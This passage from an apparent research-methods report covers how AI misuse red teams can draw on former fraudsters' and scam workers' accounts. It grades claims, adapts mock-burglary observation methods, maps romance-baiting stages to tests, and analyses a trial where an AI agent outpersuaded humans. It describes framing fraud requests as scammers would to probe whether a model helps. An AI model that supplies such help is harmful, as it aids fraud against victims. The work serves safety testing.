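Criminologists have often compared what offenders say about their arrests and sentences with official files, and have found the accounts more accurate than a skeptic might expect. Marquis and Ebener (1981), in *Quality of Prisoner Self-Reports*, found that prisoners do not, on average, deny arrests and convictions. Daylor, Blalock and colleagues (2019), in *Who tells the truth?*, asked 339 former jail inmates whether they had been arrested in the year after their release, and 80% answered correctly.

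A percentage like this can make answers look more accurate than they are, as Jansson, Hesse and Fridell (2008) explain in *Validity of self-reported criminal justice system involvement in substance abusing women*. If 5% of people have a record, and an unrelated 5% say they have one, the answers and the files will still agree about 90% of the time, because most people will correctly say no. Researchers therefore also use kappa, a statistic that is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

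Jansson and colleagues interviewed 106 Swedish women about five years after compulsory treatment for drug or alcohol abuse, and compared their answers with the national crime register. These are the results for the whole period:

| Subject | Answers that matched the register | Women with a record who didn't report it | Women without a record who reported one | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prison | 85% | 37% | 10% | 0.51 |
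| Theft | 70% | 34% | 28% | 0.37 |
| Drug offences | 63% | 40% | 35% | 0.24 |
| Violence | 74% | 71% | 9% | 0.23 |

The 74% agreement on violence is misleading, because 71% of the women with a violence charge on record didn't mention one. The register listed violence for 27% of the women and 14% reported it, so chance alone would have produced about 67% agreement. For theft and drugs, over-reporting and under-reporting roughly balanced, so the totals were about right even though many individual answers were wrong, but a red team with two advisers can't count on errors cancelling out.

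The comparison doesn't establish that the women were hiding their violence, because the interviewers asked about convictions, while the researchers counted charges in the register whether or not they led to a conviction. A woman who had been acquitted could answer truthfully and still count as having left something out. Forgetting doesn't explain the pattern well either, because the women's answers about violence matched the register less closely for recent years than for earlier ones.

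Fraud has had less attention in these comparisons. *Labeling and intergenerational transmission of crime* warns that people are less inclined to report fraud and sexual offences, and more likely to exaggerate violence. The Swedish women understated violence, so there is no general rule for which crimes people will hide. It probably depends on who is asking and what the person answering could lose or, like a paid adviser, gain.

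Researchers have not found a reliable way to identify people who give wrong answers. Daylor and colleagues tested 25 possible predictors, including intelligence, drug use and a measure of how much people try to make a good impression. Only a measure of criminal thinking mattered, and people who scored low on it were more likely to leave out arrests. With 25 predictors, one might well look important by chance. Marquis and Ebener also failed to identify which kinds of prisoners were prone to lying or other errors. A red team therefore has no good basis for believing everything an adviser says because the adviser seems honest, and it should judge each claim separately.

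Files can also be wrong or incomplete, and they leave out most of what a red team wants to know. A court record may confirm that someone committed fraud in 2021 without describing how they calmed a nervous victim. Abandoned crimes are even less well documented. *Examining the Risks and Difficulties Related to Noncompleted and Completed Sexual Offences* points out that the authorities don't typically record sexual offences that the offender broke off. It argues that offenders' accounts are the best source on such events, but recommends adding police or forensic records. Accurate answers about past convictions are some evidence of honesty, but the offender may know that convictions are easy to check.

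### Calendars and dates

Researchers try to help people remember dates by using an event calendar, a grid with years or months along one side and parts of life, such as homes, jobs and relationships, along the other. The interviewer and the interviewee fill it in together, starting with what is easiest to remember. A person who can't remember when they divorced may remember that it was before they moved to Amsterdam.

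Life event calendars are good for finding out whether something happened, but much less so for finding out when. In *Assessing the Accuracy of Life Event Calendar Data in an Offender Sample*, the Dutch researchers van Gerwen, Blokland and Rijken (2019) used a calendar with 840 people, about four fifths of whom had a criminal record, and checked their answers against population registers. The participants were about 60 on average, and the calendar covered their lives from the age of 12.

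Only 6% of the parents gave a number of children that differed from the register, and 9% of the people who had married gave a different number of marriages. But they gave the wrong year for 11% of births, 28% of marriages and 67% of divorces. Many of these dates were only a year out, and some people may have given the year they separated instead of the year the divorce became official. People with four or more convictions had an estimated 77% chance of misdating a divorce, compared with 53% for people with none.

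Studies of arrests have had similar results. Morris and Slocum (2010), in *The Validity of Self-reported Prevalence, Frequency, and Timing of Arrest*, found that imprisoned women gave valid answers about whether and how often they had been arrested over three years, but were less accurate about when. Roberts and Wells (2010), in *Validity of Criminal Justice Contacts Reported by Inmates*, used a calendar to interview more than 700 imprisoned men, who made many errors about arrests but were more accurate about jail and prison terms. Those with the most arrests had the most difficulty, presumably because they confused one arrest with another. A scammer who sent thousands of messages may have the same trouble with dates.

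None of these studies shows that calendars improve offenders' memory, because none compares a calendar with ordinary questions. *Event history calendars and question list surveys* reports such a comparison, but with members of the general public. Researchers randomly assigned people to a calendar interview (309 people) or a standard list of questions (307), and checked their answers against what they had said a year earlier. The calendar produced better answers about moves, income, unemployment and missed work, but it also led people to report too many jobs and too many new household members.

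Interviews soon after an event seem to work better than a calendar filled in long afterwards. In *Test of Two Methods of Recall for Violent Events*, Roberts, Mulvey and colleagues (2005) used a calendar to ask 75 people about a period when they had answered weekly questions about violence. The participants reported significantly less violence on the calendar than they had in the weekly interviews, though the gap was smaller for serious incidents.

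*Reliability and Validity of Prisoner Self-Reports* (Sutton, Bellair and colleagues, 2011) compares two interviews with the same prisoners, held about three weeks apart. The prisoners' calendar answers on drug dealing, property crime and violence largely matched, which shows that the answers were consistent but not that they were accurate.

A red team needs dates mainly to judge whether an adviser's knowledge is current. To date a fraud, it can ask which phone and payment app the adviser was using at the time and which flat they were living in. People often misdate events by a year, so a small conflict with the records isn't evidence of lying. The conflict was much larger in Frank Abagnale's case, because he spent most of the years of his supposed career as an impostor in prison. Details that don't fit the date are also worth asking about, such as using ChatGPT in 2021, the year before OpenAI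 released it.

### What an untrue story can still tell you

Some criminologists think all this checking misses much of the value of an offender's story. Shaw valued even fabrications, because they reveal a person's attitudes. Lois Presser and Sveinung Sandberg, who edited *Narrative Criminology* (2015), hold that the stories people tell about themselves can help cause crimes, so a story may matter whether or not its events happened.

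But as Bernasco notes, nobody can call a story exaggerated without knowing what happened. The narrative view therefore helps a team use a false account, but not recognise one.

An untrue account is most useful to a misuse red team for showing how a fraudster might word a request. Suppose a former scammer says he only took money from people who would never miss it. Even if bank records disprove this, other scammers may think the same way and describe their victims to a chatbot as rich, greedy or insured. The team can write requests in those terms and test whether the model helps more often. Excuses can also suggest how a manager might persuade a new worker to stay, for example by calling the victims "customers" and the fraud "sales".

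A red team can learn little from an untrue account about the order of steps in a fraud, how scammers get past a bank's checks, or which messages make people pay. If a made-up method happens to work on a model, the team has still found a real flaw, but it would be wrong to say that fraudsters use it.

The listener affects the story too. The criminologist Jody Miller, another contributor to Bernasco's volume, doubts that interviews give direct access to the truth about experiences and motives. She argues that research improves when interviewers come from varied backgrounds and researchers account for those differences. Suppose an adviser tells a young engineer that his victims were fools and tells a fraud investigator that he felt terrible about them. The team may not learn what he felt, but the difference is worth recording for a study of manipulation because it shows how he adjusts to an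 audience.

### Grading a claim

Each claim should get its own grade, because the same person can know a lot about opening messages and only repeat gossip about money laundering. The procedure below is a suggestion that nobody has yet tested on a red team.

1. **Write down one claim in a form that could turn out to be false.** "Victims are lonely" is too vague. "Most of the people who paid me lived alone" will do.
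2. **Ask whether the person did it, saw it or heard about it.** Jacques argues that people possess more information about crimes the more they have been directly involved in them. Hearsay can still be right, but the team should try to reach whoever saw the event.
3. **Find out where the person learned it.** Ask about managers, manuals, films and friends. Five people who learned something from one manual count as one source. The interviewer can be a shared source too, if all five are agreeing with the same leading question.
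4. **Look for a document from the time.** Chat logs, payment records and victims' messages are good examples. If the claim is about an effect, the document has to show the effect.
5. **Note whether the person has demonstrated it.** A demonstration shows that they can do something now. It doesn't show that they did it in the past or that it worked on victims.

| Grade | What supports the claim | What a red team can do with it |
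|---|---|---|
| A | First-hand, with a document from the time that doesn't depend on the person | State it as a finding about fraud and design tests around it |
| B | First-hand, from at least two independent sources | Call it likely and design tests around it |
| C | First-hand, from one person or several who share a source | Use it as an idea for a test |
| D | Hearsay, or from an unknown source | Look for someone with direct experience |

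The team can add "demonstrated" to any grade, but the label doesn't raise the grade. If only offenders support a claim about what went on in a victim's mind, the claim should stay at C however many of them agree, because none of them could observe it.

Independence is easy to overlook, and a little arithmetic shows how much it matters. Suppose five former scammers say that offering to call everything off makes a hesitant victim more likely to pay. Before hearing them, the team thought the odds that this was true were 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. Assume also that each person is twice as likely to make the claim if it is true as if it is false. Each independent account then doubles the odds:

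odds after five accounts = (1/4) × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, or 8 to 1

Odds of 8 to 1 are a probability of 8/9, or 89%. But the interviews would sound the same if all five interviewees were repeating one manual. In that case, if the manual is twice as likely to include the claim when the claim is true as when it is false, the odds double only once, to 1 to 2, which is a probability of 33%.

| Where the five people got the claim | Independent sources | Odds | Probability |
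|---|---|---|---|
| Each from separate experience | 5 | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| Three from one manual, two from separate experience | 3 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| All from one manual | 1 | 1 to 2 | 33% |

The "twice as likely" figure is also a guess, and it may be too high for this claim, because scammers don't see what the victim would have done without the offer. If each person were just 1.2 times as likely to make the claim when it was true as when it was false, five independent accounts would raise the probability to only 38%.

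A good document can raise the probability of a claim more than agreement among many people. Suppose all five learned the claim from the manual, so the probability is 33%, and the team then obtains chat logs in which hesitant victims paid more often after such an offer. If that pattern is ten times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, the odds rise from 1:2 to 5:1, a probability of 83%.

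If genuine, the training manual would nearly settle whether scammers are taught to make the offer. It is weak evidence that the offer works, because whoever wrote it may have been guessing. The team could ask each of the five about a time when they made the offer and the victim still didn't pay, because someone who has only read about the offer may have no such occasion to describe.

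## Having offenders show what they do

Checking a former offender's account can expose false claims, but it can't recover what the person couldn't put into words. Researchers have tried to fill that gap by watching burglars and shoplifters carry out mock crimes. None of these experiments involved AI, and all concerned theft, so a red team studying fraud has to extrapolate from them.

### Why skilled people can't explain their skill

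One young burglar in a British prison told researchers that "you just, kind of, know, when you see the house", and said he didn't know how to explain it. Nee and colleagues argue that knowing without being able to explain is normal for anyone with a practised skill. They draw on psychologists' studies of experts in fields such as chess, music and medicine. According to those studies, experts differ from beginners in what they notice, how they organise it in memory, and how little they need to think before acting.

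Experts notice relevant cues without meaning to, and find it very hard to stop. They store what they have learned in chunks, each linking a familiar combination of cues to a response that has worked before. An experienced burglar takes in a window, a gate and a driveway together as a promising house, where a beginner looks at each separately. With enough practice the response becomes automatic, which leaves attention free for surprises. Some burglars have described searching a house almost automatically while they listened for the owner coming home.

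Interviews with skilled people are likely to have gaps. A fraudster may remember deciding that a victim was frightened but not what made him think so, and he may leave out a step because he no longer notices it as a separate step.

### Mock burglaries

*New methods for examining expertise in burglars in natural and simulated environments* (Nee, White and colleagues, 2015) compared six former burglars, who had each committed several hundred burglaries, with six postgraduate students who had never offended. Householders were reluctant to let former burglars in, so the researchers used a house where the police normally conducted interviews. Each man wore a head-mounted camera and touched whatever he would have stolen. He also burgled a simple virtual copy of the house on a laptop, and half of each group did this first.

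In the real house, all six burglars went in at the back and all six students at the front. The burglars typically spent 58% of their time in the areas with the most valuable goods, compared with 20% for the students. One upstairs room contained recording equipment, which is unusual in a home. The burglars were suspicious of the room and took five items from it between them, while the students took 26. The burglars' typical haul was worth £4,875 and the students' £3,945, but with only six people in each group, that difference could be due to chance.

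On the laptop, the two groups used the same doors as before, but the gap in how they searched nearly disappeared. The burglars spent 44% of their time in the valuable areas and the students spent 37%. The researchers call behaviour in the two houses almost identical, which is fair for the doors but not for the searching. They also say the basic graphics made it too obvious what to steal. A red team could make a similar mistake by giving a former fraudster a target so easy that anyone could succeed.

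For their 2019 study, Nee and colleagues built a virtual street of five terraced houses. They compared 56 imprisoned burglars vetted for experience with 50 prisoners who had never burgled a house and 55 non-offenders recruited through places such as job centres. Participants looked around for as long as they liked, then chose one house and searched its three floors.

| Average or share | Burglars | Other prisoners | Non-offenders |
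|---|---|---|---|
| Distance covered before going in | 115 m | 95 m | 80 m |
| Chose a house at the end of the row | 73% | 44% | 49% |
| Went in at the back | 52% | 38% | 31% |
| Time in the house | 8.3 min | 8.5 min | 6.7 min |
| Items taken | 15 | 17 | 20 |
| Value of items | €2,571 | €2,597 | €2,927 |

The choice of house is the clearest sign of burglary experience, because the burglars differed from the other prisoners as well as from the non-offenders. End houses are easier to get into and out of. The result for back doors is weaker than reported, because Nee and colleagues give a p-value of 0.04 but a standard chi-squared test on their counts gives 0.07. If the groups had the same preferences, differences at least this large would occur about seven times in 100.

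The burglars were also better at finding small, valuable things. The researchers had hidden a ring, a necklace and a passport in a jewellery box inside a filing cabinet. Of the burglars, 14 or 15 took each item, compared with at most eight people in either of the other groups.

Nee and colleagues expected burglars to work faster and leave with more, but the non-offenders finished sooner and took slightly more valuable goods. The non-offenders rushed from room to room picking up televisions and computers, which would be hard to carry down a real street, while the burglars kept looking for things that fit in a pocket. This plausibly explains the result, but the researchers came up with the explanation after seeing the data. Their theory also becomes harder to test if both fast and slow burglaries count as signs of expertise. A red team should decide before a session what skilled behaviour would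 look like, and shouldn't assume it means quick success.

In *A comparison of younger and older burglars undertaking virtual burglaries*, Meenaghan, Nee and colleagues (2023) used a version of the same street to see whether burglars keep improving. They compared 36 burglars who had entered prison by the age of 20 with 32 who had entered later and were 39 on average. The older men took longer to choose a house (132 seconds, compared with 77), but covered less ground inside it (119 metres, compared with 153) and took fewer bulky electrical goods. The groups didn't differ reliably in which house they chose, which door they used or how many hidden items they found.

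The researchers conclude that burglars learn the basics early and refine them later. But age may explain some of the differences between the older and younger men. Of the older men, 82% usually or always worked alone, compared with 29% of the younger ones, and a television is easier for two people to carry. The experiment also had no group of non-burglars, so it can't show how much the younger men had already learned.

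The most popular house in that experiment was the only one with a burglar alarm. This fits what burglars say about alarms, but the house was also the farthest away, and a virtual alarm carries no risk of arrest.

### Thinking aloud

A record of where burglars went doesn't show why they went there, so researchers ask participants to think aloud, saying whatever comes to mind, even if it seems irrelevant.

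For *PAUSED for Thought*, Taylor (2017) walked with two convicted burglars, "Ryan" and "Trevor", one at a time, through areas of an English city where burglary was common. The burglars wore small microphones and talked as if chatting to a companion. Ryan called one house ideal but immediately rejected a very similar one on the same street because it had cars on the drive and an open window. When a woman drove away from another house nearby, he took that as a sign that the house was now empty.

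Taylor concluded that both men began by treating every house as a possible target and then looked for reasons to rule it out. An interviewer who only asks what attracts burglars to a house could easily miss this. Two people are too few to show that burglars generally think this way, but a red team could still ask a former fraudster what would make them decide not to target someone.

Sergiou et al. (2024) worked with 200 burglars in four Dutch prisons. Each man wore a headset that tracked his eyes and explored two virtual neighbourhoods, looking for opportunities to burgle. He then thought aloud while watching a recording of one of his visits, and was interviewed at the end. Researchers tried to interrupt the replay only when he fell silent, for example by asking why he had changed direction.

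Some burglars gave very different answers in the two parts of the session. During the replay, one complained that the neighbours saw everything and said, "No, I wouldn't break into this neighborhood." He later told the interviewer, "Nothing deters me, couldn't care less." The replay also helped explain the eye-tracking data. Burglars who noticed children's toys outside said that families with young children, and their neighbours, tend to keep watch.

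This comparison probably makes interviews look worse than they are. The interview came last, when the men may have felt they had already answered, and it asked about their habits in general, not about the street they had just seen. Sergiou et al. give striking examples but don't count how often the answers conflicted. They acknowledge that they needed a comparison group that was interviewed without the replay.

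Researchers disagree about when people should think aloud. Taylor prefers them to talk during the task, because memory then has less time to distort what they say. Sergiou et al. prefer them to talk while watching a replay, because talking during the task takes mental effort and can change how people do it. The choice may depend on the type of fraud. Someone typing messages can think aloud while waiting for a reply, but someone on a phone call can't, so a red team would need to record the call and play it back.

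Jacques, Lasky and Fisher (2015), in *Seeing the Offenders' Perspective Through the Eye-Tracking Device*, fitted eye-tracking equipment to 39 active shoplifters, who then simulated thefts in shops. The video helped participants remember what they had done and let researchers check their accounts. But the equipment could be inaccurate about what people saw at the edge of their vision, and some participants felt it made them stand out. Both problems matter because shoplifting involves watching for staff without attracting attention.

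Covert observation avoids making thieves self-conscious. Dabney et al. watched 105 incidents of shoplifting through a shop's security cameras, and what they saw cast doubt on existing profiles of shoplifters. But nobody could ask the shoplifters what they had been thinking.

### What observation added

Observation mostly confirmed what burglars had already told interviewers. They had described back doors, bedrooms and small valuables long before researchers built virtual streets to watch them. In the Dutch study, burglars talked about the same four subjects that earlier research had identified: layout (85% of the men), security (80%), signs that someone was home (60%) and signs of wealth (53%). Nee and Taylor, in *Examining burglars' target selection*, had already found a "striking similarity" between the results of interviews, experiments and fieldwork.

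That is reassuring for a red team that has time only for interviews. The new findings were mostly about how burglars make and carry out decisions, such as how a departing car changes their view of a house or how long they keep searching after finding something worth taking. Observation might add more in fraud, where researchers have done fewer interviews, but a team would also have less earlier work to check the results against.

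### From houses to conversations

Participants in a simulation face no real danger but may still react to the idea of it. On a scale from 1 (completely comfortable) to 10, burglars in the virtual street rated their discomfort at 5.2 on average, compared with 2.5 for non-offenders. Nee and colleagues take this as evidence that the simulation brought back the feeling of a real crime. But prisoners who had never burgled a house averaged 4.7, so much of the discomfort may have come from acting out a crime in prison in front of a researcher.

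The vetting relied largely on the burglars' own word and also on what they said during the mock burglary. Using those remarks to vet them may have exaggerated the differences between the groups. A red team would have the same problem if it selected fraudsters because they sounded expert in a session, then cited that session as proof of their expertise.

The biggest difficulty in applying these findings to fraud is that fraudsters rarely learn which part of an attempt worked. A burglar who opens a drawer sees immediately whether it contains jewellery, so practice can teach him where to look. Without that feedback, years of practice could give a fraudster confident, automatic habits that make little difference to whether people pay.

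Former fraudsters may also perform poorly for reasons unrelated to persuasion. Meenaghan and colleagues explain that experts who meet something unfamiliar have to stop acting automatically and think. Someone who always worked by telephone may look clumsy in a chat window, and the team would mainly be watching them learn the software.

Online fraud has one advantage for researchers, because the messages already record what the fraudster did. With legal advice and after removing victims' details, a team might replay a fraudster's old conversations to them and ask them to think aloud. Researchers could use the same method in a simulated romance scam, like the one in which bots outperformed humans. That experiment's success rates show who did better, but not what the humans noticed or why they changed approach.

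### A plan for an observed session

This untested plan adapts the burglary methods to fraud. It is for one former fraudster who has already passed vetting and agreed terms, with two staff present. Anyone whom traffickers forced to run scams should comment on a recording instead of doing the task.

1. **Interview (45 minutes, a few days earlier).** Ask how the person chose people to approach, what made them change course and when they gave up. Write down three to five claims that the task could contradict, but don't tell the participant which ones.
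2. **Practice (10 minutes).** Let them use the chat system for something harmless, such as persuading a simulated person to watch a film, while they get used to thinking aloud.
3. **Task (two conversations of 15 minutes).** Use a closed system with no connection to the internet, and invented targets. The goal should be a harmless substitute for money, such as a made-up code word. Make one target someone the participant might decide to leave alone. Staff say only "What are you thinking?" after a long silence.
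4. **Replay (30 minutes).** Pause where the participant hesitated, changed tone or ignored a refusal. Ask "What was happening here?" and avoid suggesting an answer.
5. **Follow-up (20 minutes).** Discuss the claims from the interview that didn't match the task. Ask what was unrealistic about the exercise before asking why the person acted differently.
6. **Debriefing (15 minutes).** Talk about how the session felt, and agree when someone will next check in.

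Meenaghan, Nee and colleagues (2020), in *Expertise, Emotion and Specialization in the Development of Persistent Burglary*, used the opposite order. They had 70 burglars complete a virtual burglary before a 45-minute interview because they expected the task to bring back memories and build rapport. Starting with the task is better for collecting as much detail as possible. Interviewing first gives the team an account that the task hasn't influenced, but participants may then try to act as they said they would. Leaving a few days between the interview and the task should reduce this problem. If the team meets the same person more than once, it can start a later session with the task.

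The target can be a language model playing a character or an adult who has agreed to take part. A model can start from the same character and instructions each time and can't lose money, but it may be easier to deceive than a person. An adult reacts more naturally but knows the conversation is a test. It makes sense to start with a model and bring in a person only if the model's replies are too unrealistic to be useful. That person should know that the other participant will try to deceive them, should use invented details, and should be able to stop at any time.

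The team should record differences between words and actions without assuming that the actions are more truthful. These entries are invented:

| Subject | In the interview | During the task | During the replay | What the team does next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | "I always studied people first." | Opened one of six profile pages | Said there was no point, because the person was invented | Tries a richer profile before calling the claim exaggerated |
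| Giving up | "If they said no, I stopped." | Continued after two refusals | Hadn't noticed the first refusal | Asks about a real occasion when they stopped |
| Noticing doubt | Didn't mention it | Changed tone after a short reply | Said the reply "felt colder" | Varies the length and wording of replies to see which matters |

The third entry is the kind of skill an interview could miss, and it goes into the notes as "demonstrated".

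Staff should end the task if any of these things happens:

- The participant or the person playing the target asks to stop, or either becomes distressed.
- The participant seems excited by deceiving the target, or doesn't want to finish when time is up.
- Real names, accounts or contact details enter the conversation.
- The participant tries to reach anyone outside the closed system or asks to keep a copy of the messages.
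- The team has what it needs. Nobody should go on improving a deception that already works.

For someone who has left crime, the main danger may be enjoying the session. Trevor told Taylor about his burglaries, "I got a buzz from doing it, I was addicted to it." Meenaghan and colleagues found that excitement was a strong reason for starting burglary, and that habit gradually replaced it. The team therefore shouldn't give participants scores, prizes or praise for fooling a target. If a participant found one type of fraud especially hard to give up, the task should involve a different type.

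None of the prisoners in the 2019 experiment said that taking part would make them consider burglary again, and many of their comments showed remorse. But researchers asked them straight afterwards, while they were in prison and couldn't burgle a house. A former fraudster who goes home after a red-teaming session may have a phone and everything else they need to commit fraud again.

Taylor consulted police and probation staff, and took only people officially assessed as a low risk of reoffending. Taylor later regretted how much responsibility this placed on the participants' caseworkers. A company should check that the session doesn't breach any conditions of the person's release, but it shouldn't expect a probation officer to guarantee that the session is safe. The company can also ask the participant what might tempt them, and whether they would like a friend or support worker nearby.

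Someone who doesn't assess the participant's work should call them the next day and again a week later. The participant should know that they won't lose their fee if they admit to temptation. A participant who would prefer not to deceive anyone, even in a simulation, can watch a recorded exercise and say where they would have acted differently. The team would then learn less about what the participant does automatically, but could still learn what the participant notices.

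## Turning accounts into tests of AI misuse

After its interviews and observed sessions, a red team has notes on how people committed fraud. To test a model with them, it has to turn them into tasks with results it can count. Criminologists organise such notes into a crime script, a step-by-step description of how people carry out a type of crime, from preparation to exit. At each step, a model might help the criminal and a safeguard might hinder them.

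The fullest attempt to turn interviews into tests is a study of romance-baiting, a fraud in which scammers spend weeks befriending or courting someone by text message, then persuade them to put money into a fake cryptocurrency platform. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed people who had worked inside these operations, then ran the simulated scam in which bots got 46% of people to install an app and humans got 18%.

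### Writing a crime script

The idea of a script comes from cognitive science. People who walk into a restaurant know without much thought that they will wait for a table, order, eat, pay and leave. In *The Procedural Analysis of Offending and Its Relevance for Situational Prevention*, Derek Cornish (1994) proposed describing crimes the same way, because researchers often knew a lot about one part of a crime and little about the rest. In professional car theft, for example, the police might focus more on how thieves disguise a stolen car than on what would have prevented the theft, because their job is to catch thieves. An AI company has a similar problem if it mainly knows the parts of a scam that appear in its logs.

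Scripts can be more or less specific. The restaurant script covers both a cafeteria and an expensive restaurant, though the details differ. Cornish calls narrower versions like these "tracks". A red team should write its script for one track, because "fraud" is far too broad for a test, and even "romance scam" covers both the stranger who needs money for a hospital bill and the one with an investment tip.

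A script can follow one offender's account or combine several accounts with other sources. Combining them is usually better for fraud, because few people see a whole operation. Researchers have also written scripts without interviewing offenders. *SCRIPTMIND* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used police call records, and *PreScam* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used reports from the public.

There is no correct number of stages. Gressel and colleagues use three for romance-baiting, while *Real-time Chatbot Romance Scam Detection in Stage Classification* (2026) uses seven for romance scams. In *Crime scripting* (2021), Dehghanniri and Borrion reviewed over 100 scripts published between 1994 and 2018, but they say in another paper that little has been published on how to write one. A workable rule for a red team is to start a new stage whenever something changes that the test would have to reflect,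 such as who is doing the work or what they want from the victim.

### What scam workers described

Gressel and colleagues spoke to 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025. Of these, 115 were low-level workers, mostly survivors of trafficking, and 30 had other roles, including team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers found them through charities, survivors' networks and existing contacts, and took notes instead of recording the interviews, to protect the interviewees. They also interviewed five victims.

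In the stage workers call the "hook", they message large numbers of strangers and drop anyone who seems poor, suspicious or slow to reply. During the "line", they build trust with the remaining targets over weeks or months, following a written playbook. Senior staff then take over for the "sinker" and persuade the victim to invest. Handovers like this came up in 127 of the 145 interviews. A low-level worker may never see the theft, and one told the researchers, "I do not know how they cheat the money".

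The researchers mapped a division of about 300 staff in Myanmar, using floor plans that trafficked workers sketched and staffing figures that the operation's personnel staff confirmed. In that division, 87% of staff worked on the hook and the line, which are mostly scripted conversation. This is good evidence about one division, but the paper's summary applies the 87% to "scam labor" in general, and other divisions may be organised differently.

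From late 2024 the researchers also asked about AI. All 34 insiders they interviewed from then on said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, mostly to improve the tone of their messages, translate them and draft replies. Fewer than 35% described more ambitious experiments, such as one worker using AI to keep several conversations going at once. Nobody reported an AI that handled the whole trust-building stage alone. Insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than the models.

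The 34 insiders know whether they used ChatGPT at work, and OpenAI's reports confirm that scam operations have used its models. But the insiders aren't a random sample, and some may have worked in the same compound.

Interviewees' answers are most useful for showing what kind of help to test for. Translating a message or making it sound warmer requires no knowledge of crime. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models for help with the stages of romance scams, identity theft and the impersonation of company executives. Only 5.6% of the models' responses contained material ready for criminal use, and the researchers concluded that models gave criminals little help of this kind. That finding is compatible with daily use of models in scam compounds, because a model that refuses to plan a romance scam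 may still translate a friendly message for someone running one.

### A script with tests attached

The table below turns the insiders' accounts into a script, adding preparation and exit to the three stages. Only the test for the line stage comes from Gressel and colleagues. The other tests are suggestions.

| Stage | What insiders described | Could a model take it over? | Harmless stand-in | What to count |
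|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Managers buy identities, and workers use them to open accounts | It could write the profile but not buy the identity | An invented profile on a closed system | Profiles that a reviewer considers usable |
| Hook | Workers contact strangers and find out about their work, family and investments | Mostly. Some insiders said bots already sent the greetings | A simulated stranger with invented personal details | Details the model collects |
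| Line | Workers build trust, following a playbook | Possibly. Insiders reported help with drafting and translation | A request to install a harmless app | People who install it |
| Sinker | Senior staff persuade the victim to invest | Less likely for now. Insiders thought it too important to automate | Tokens with no value | Tokens the simulated victim sends |
| Exit | Managers abandon the victim and launder the money | Unclear from these accounts | None until investigators have filled the gap | Nothing yet |

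For the hook, counting the personal details a model collects is a very close stand-in for measuring the real task. Workers had to collect a set list of facts in the first few conversations, and their team used those facts to decide whether to continue. The test can ask the model to do the same job with invented facts. It would also cover the frauds Harding and colleagues point out, in which the criminal wants data before money.

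A red team that starts from offenders' accounts would probably spend most of its time on the hook and the line. If it relied on its own imagination, it might well begin with the demand for money, because that part looks like a crime.

### Seven days with two strangers

To test the line, Gressel and colleagues recruited volunteers, mainly from one university's community. Of the 32 who started the main trial, 22 finished. Each participant texted two partners on WhatsApp for a week, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each, and believed both were human.

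One partner was a person recruited from the university and trained for six hours. The other was an AI agent that used two commercial models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, plus software to help it remember earlier days and make its style and timing look human. Both followed a seven-day plan based on scammers' playbooks and victims' chats, but kept the conversation platonic. On the last day, each asked the participant to install an app. This tested participants' willingness to do what a new friend asked. The apps were safe, so no one's money was at risk.

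In questionnaires about trust, participants rated the AI higher than the human for emotional trust and sense of connection. They also rated it higher for reliability and online trust, but those differences could more easily be due to chance. Participants sent the AI between 70% and 80% of their messages, and one described it as "a very good listener".

When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly picked which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, since few had seriously doubted their partner during the week. Hindsight probably helped, but guessing would have produced about 11 correct answers, so the conversations must have contained clues. The trial therefore shows how people behave when they aren't looking for an AI. Most scam victims aren't looking for one either, though a warning might change that.

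### What the interviews contributed

The interviews influenced less of the trial than its description might suggest. Much of the trial's content came from playbooks and victims' messages from actual scams.

| Design choice | Where it came from | Could the team have made it without interviewing insiders? |
|---|---|---|
| Test trust-building, and leave out the investment fraud | Insiders' accounts of who does which job, along with ethical limits | Perhaps, but without knowing that most staff in one division worked on these stages |
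| Use commercial models | Insiders named ChatGPT | Yes, from AI companies' reports on misuse |
| Give both partners a seven-day plan and a life story | Playbooks and victims' chats | Yes, if it could get the documents |
| Ask people to install an app | Scammers get victims to install fake investment platforms | Yes, victims know this |
| Measure trust with questionnaires | Psychology | Yes |
| Compare an AI working alone with a human | The researchers' own question | Yes |

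The last choice doesn't match what the insiders described. All 34 reported using a chatbot to help them write and translate, but the trial compared a human partner with an AI that worked without one. A red team repeating the trial should add a third partner, a person helped by a chatbot. That partner might do better than either of the others, or no better than the AI alone.

The trial also used only English, although translation was among the insiders' most common uses of ChatGPT. It therefore couldn't detect whether a model helps a scam operation most by letting workers write in languages they can't speak. That could be true even if the model builds trust in English about as well as a human does.

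Researchers who knew people inside the compounds may have found it easier to get the playbooks. So a red team that asks an adviser only for memories could miss a copy of the instructions, the most valuable thing the adviser can offer. The team would need legal advice before accepting a copy, especially if it contains victims' details.

### How much weight 46% can bear

The percentages correspond to 10 people who installed the AI's app and four who installed the human's. With only 22 participants, the true rates could plausibly range from 27% to 65% for the AI and from 7% to 39% for the human.

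Gressel and colleagues call the difference significant, but whether it is depends on which participants complied. Each participant was paired with both the human and the AI, so only those who complied with one and not the other provide evidence of a difference. If all four who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, a standard exact test gives a p-value of 0.03. If even one of them didn't, the p-value is at least 0.07, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The result for overall trust is stronger, with a p-value of 0.007.

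The two partners also recommended different apps, a puzzle app from the human and a productivity app from the AI, and gave different reasons for asking. Some participants may have had more use for one app than the other. Both partners had introduced themselves as part of the study team, so some people may have installed an app to help the researchers, which is very different from sending savings to a stranger.

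Gressel and colleagues argue that their staff were probably worse at this than real scammers, who have months of practice and are often under threat. If so, the 18% is too low to serve as a benchmark for human scammers. They also argue that their participants were probably more digitally literate than typical victims, so the AI could do better against vulnerable people. But participants had also agreed to chat every day and received a modest payment for finishing, whereas a real target can just stop replying. Counting everyone who started the main trial, including the 10 who dropped out, the AI succeeded with 31% and the human with 13%.

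Other writers have already begun to drop these qualifications when they repeat the result. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026) cites the 46% and 18% as "direct empirical evidence" that AI already outperforms human operators at building trust and getting people to comply. The trial supports the narrower claim that AI systems available in 2025 could keep up a friendly conversation for a week and get some people to do a small favour, and that they did this at least as well as briefly trained university staff.

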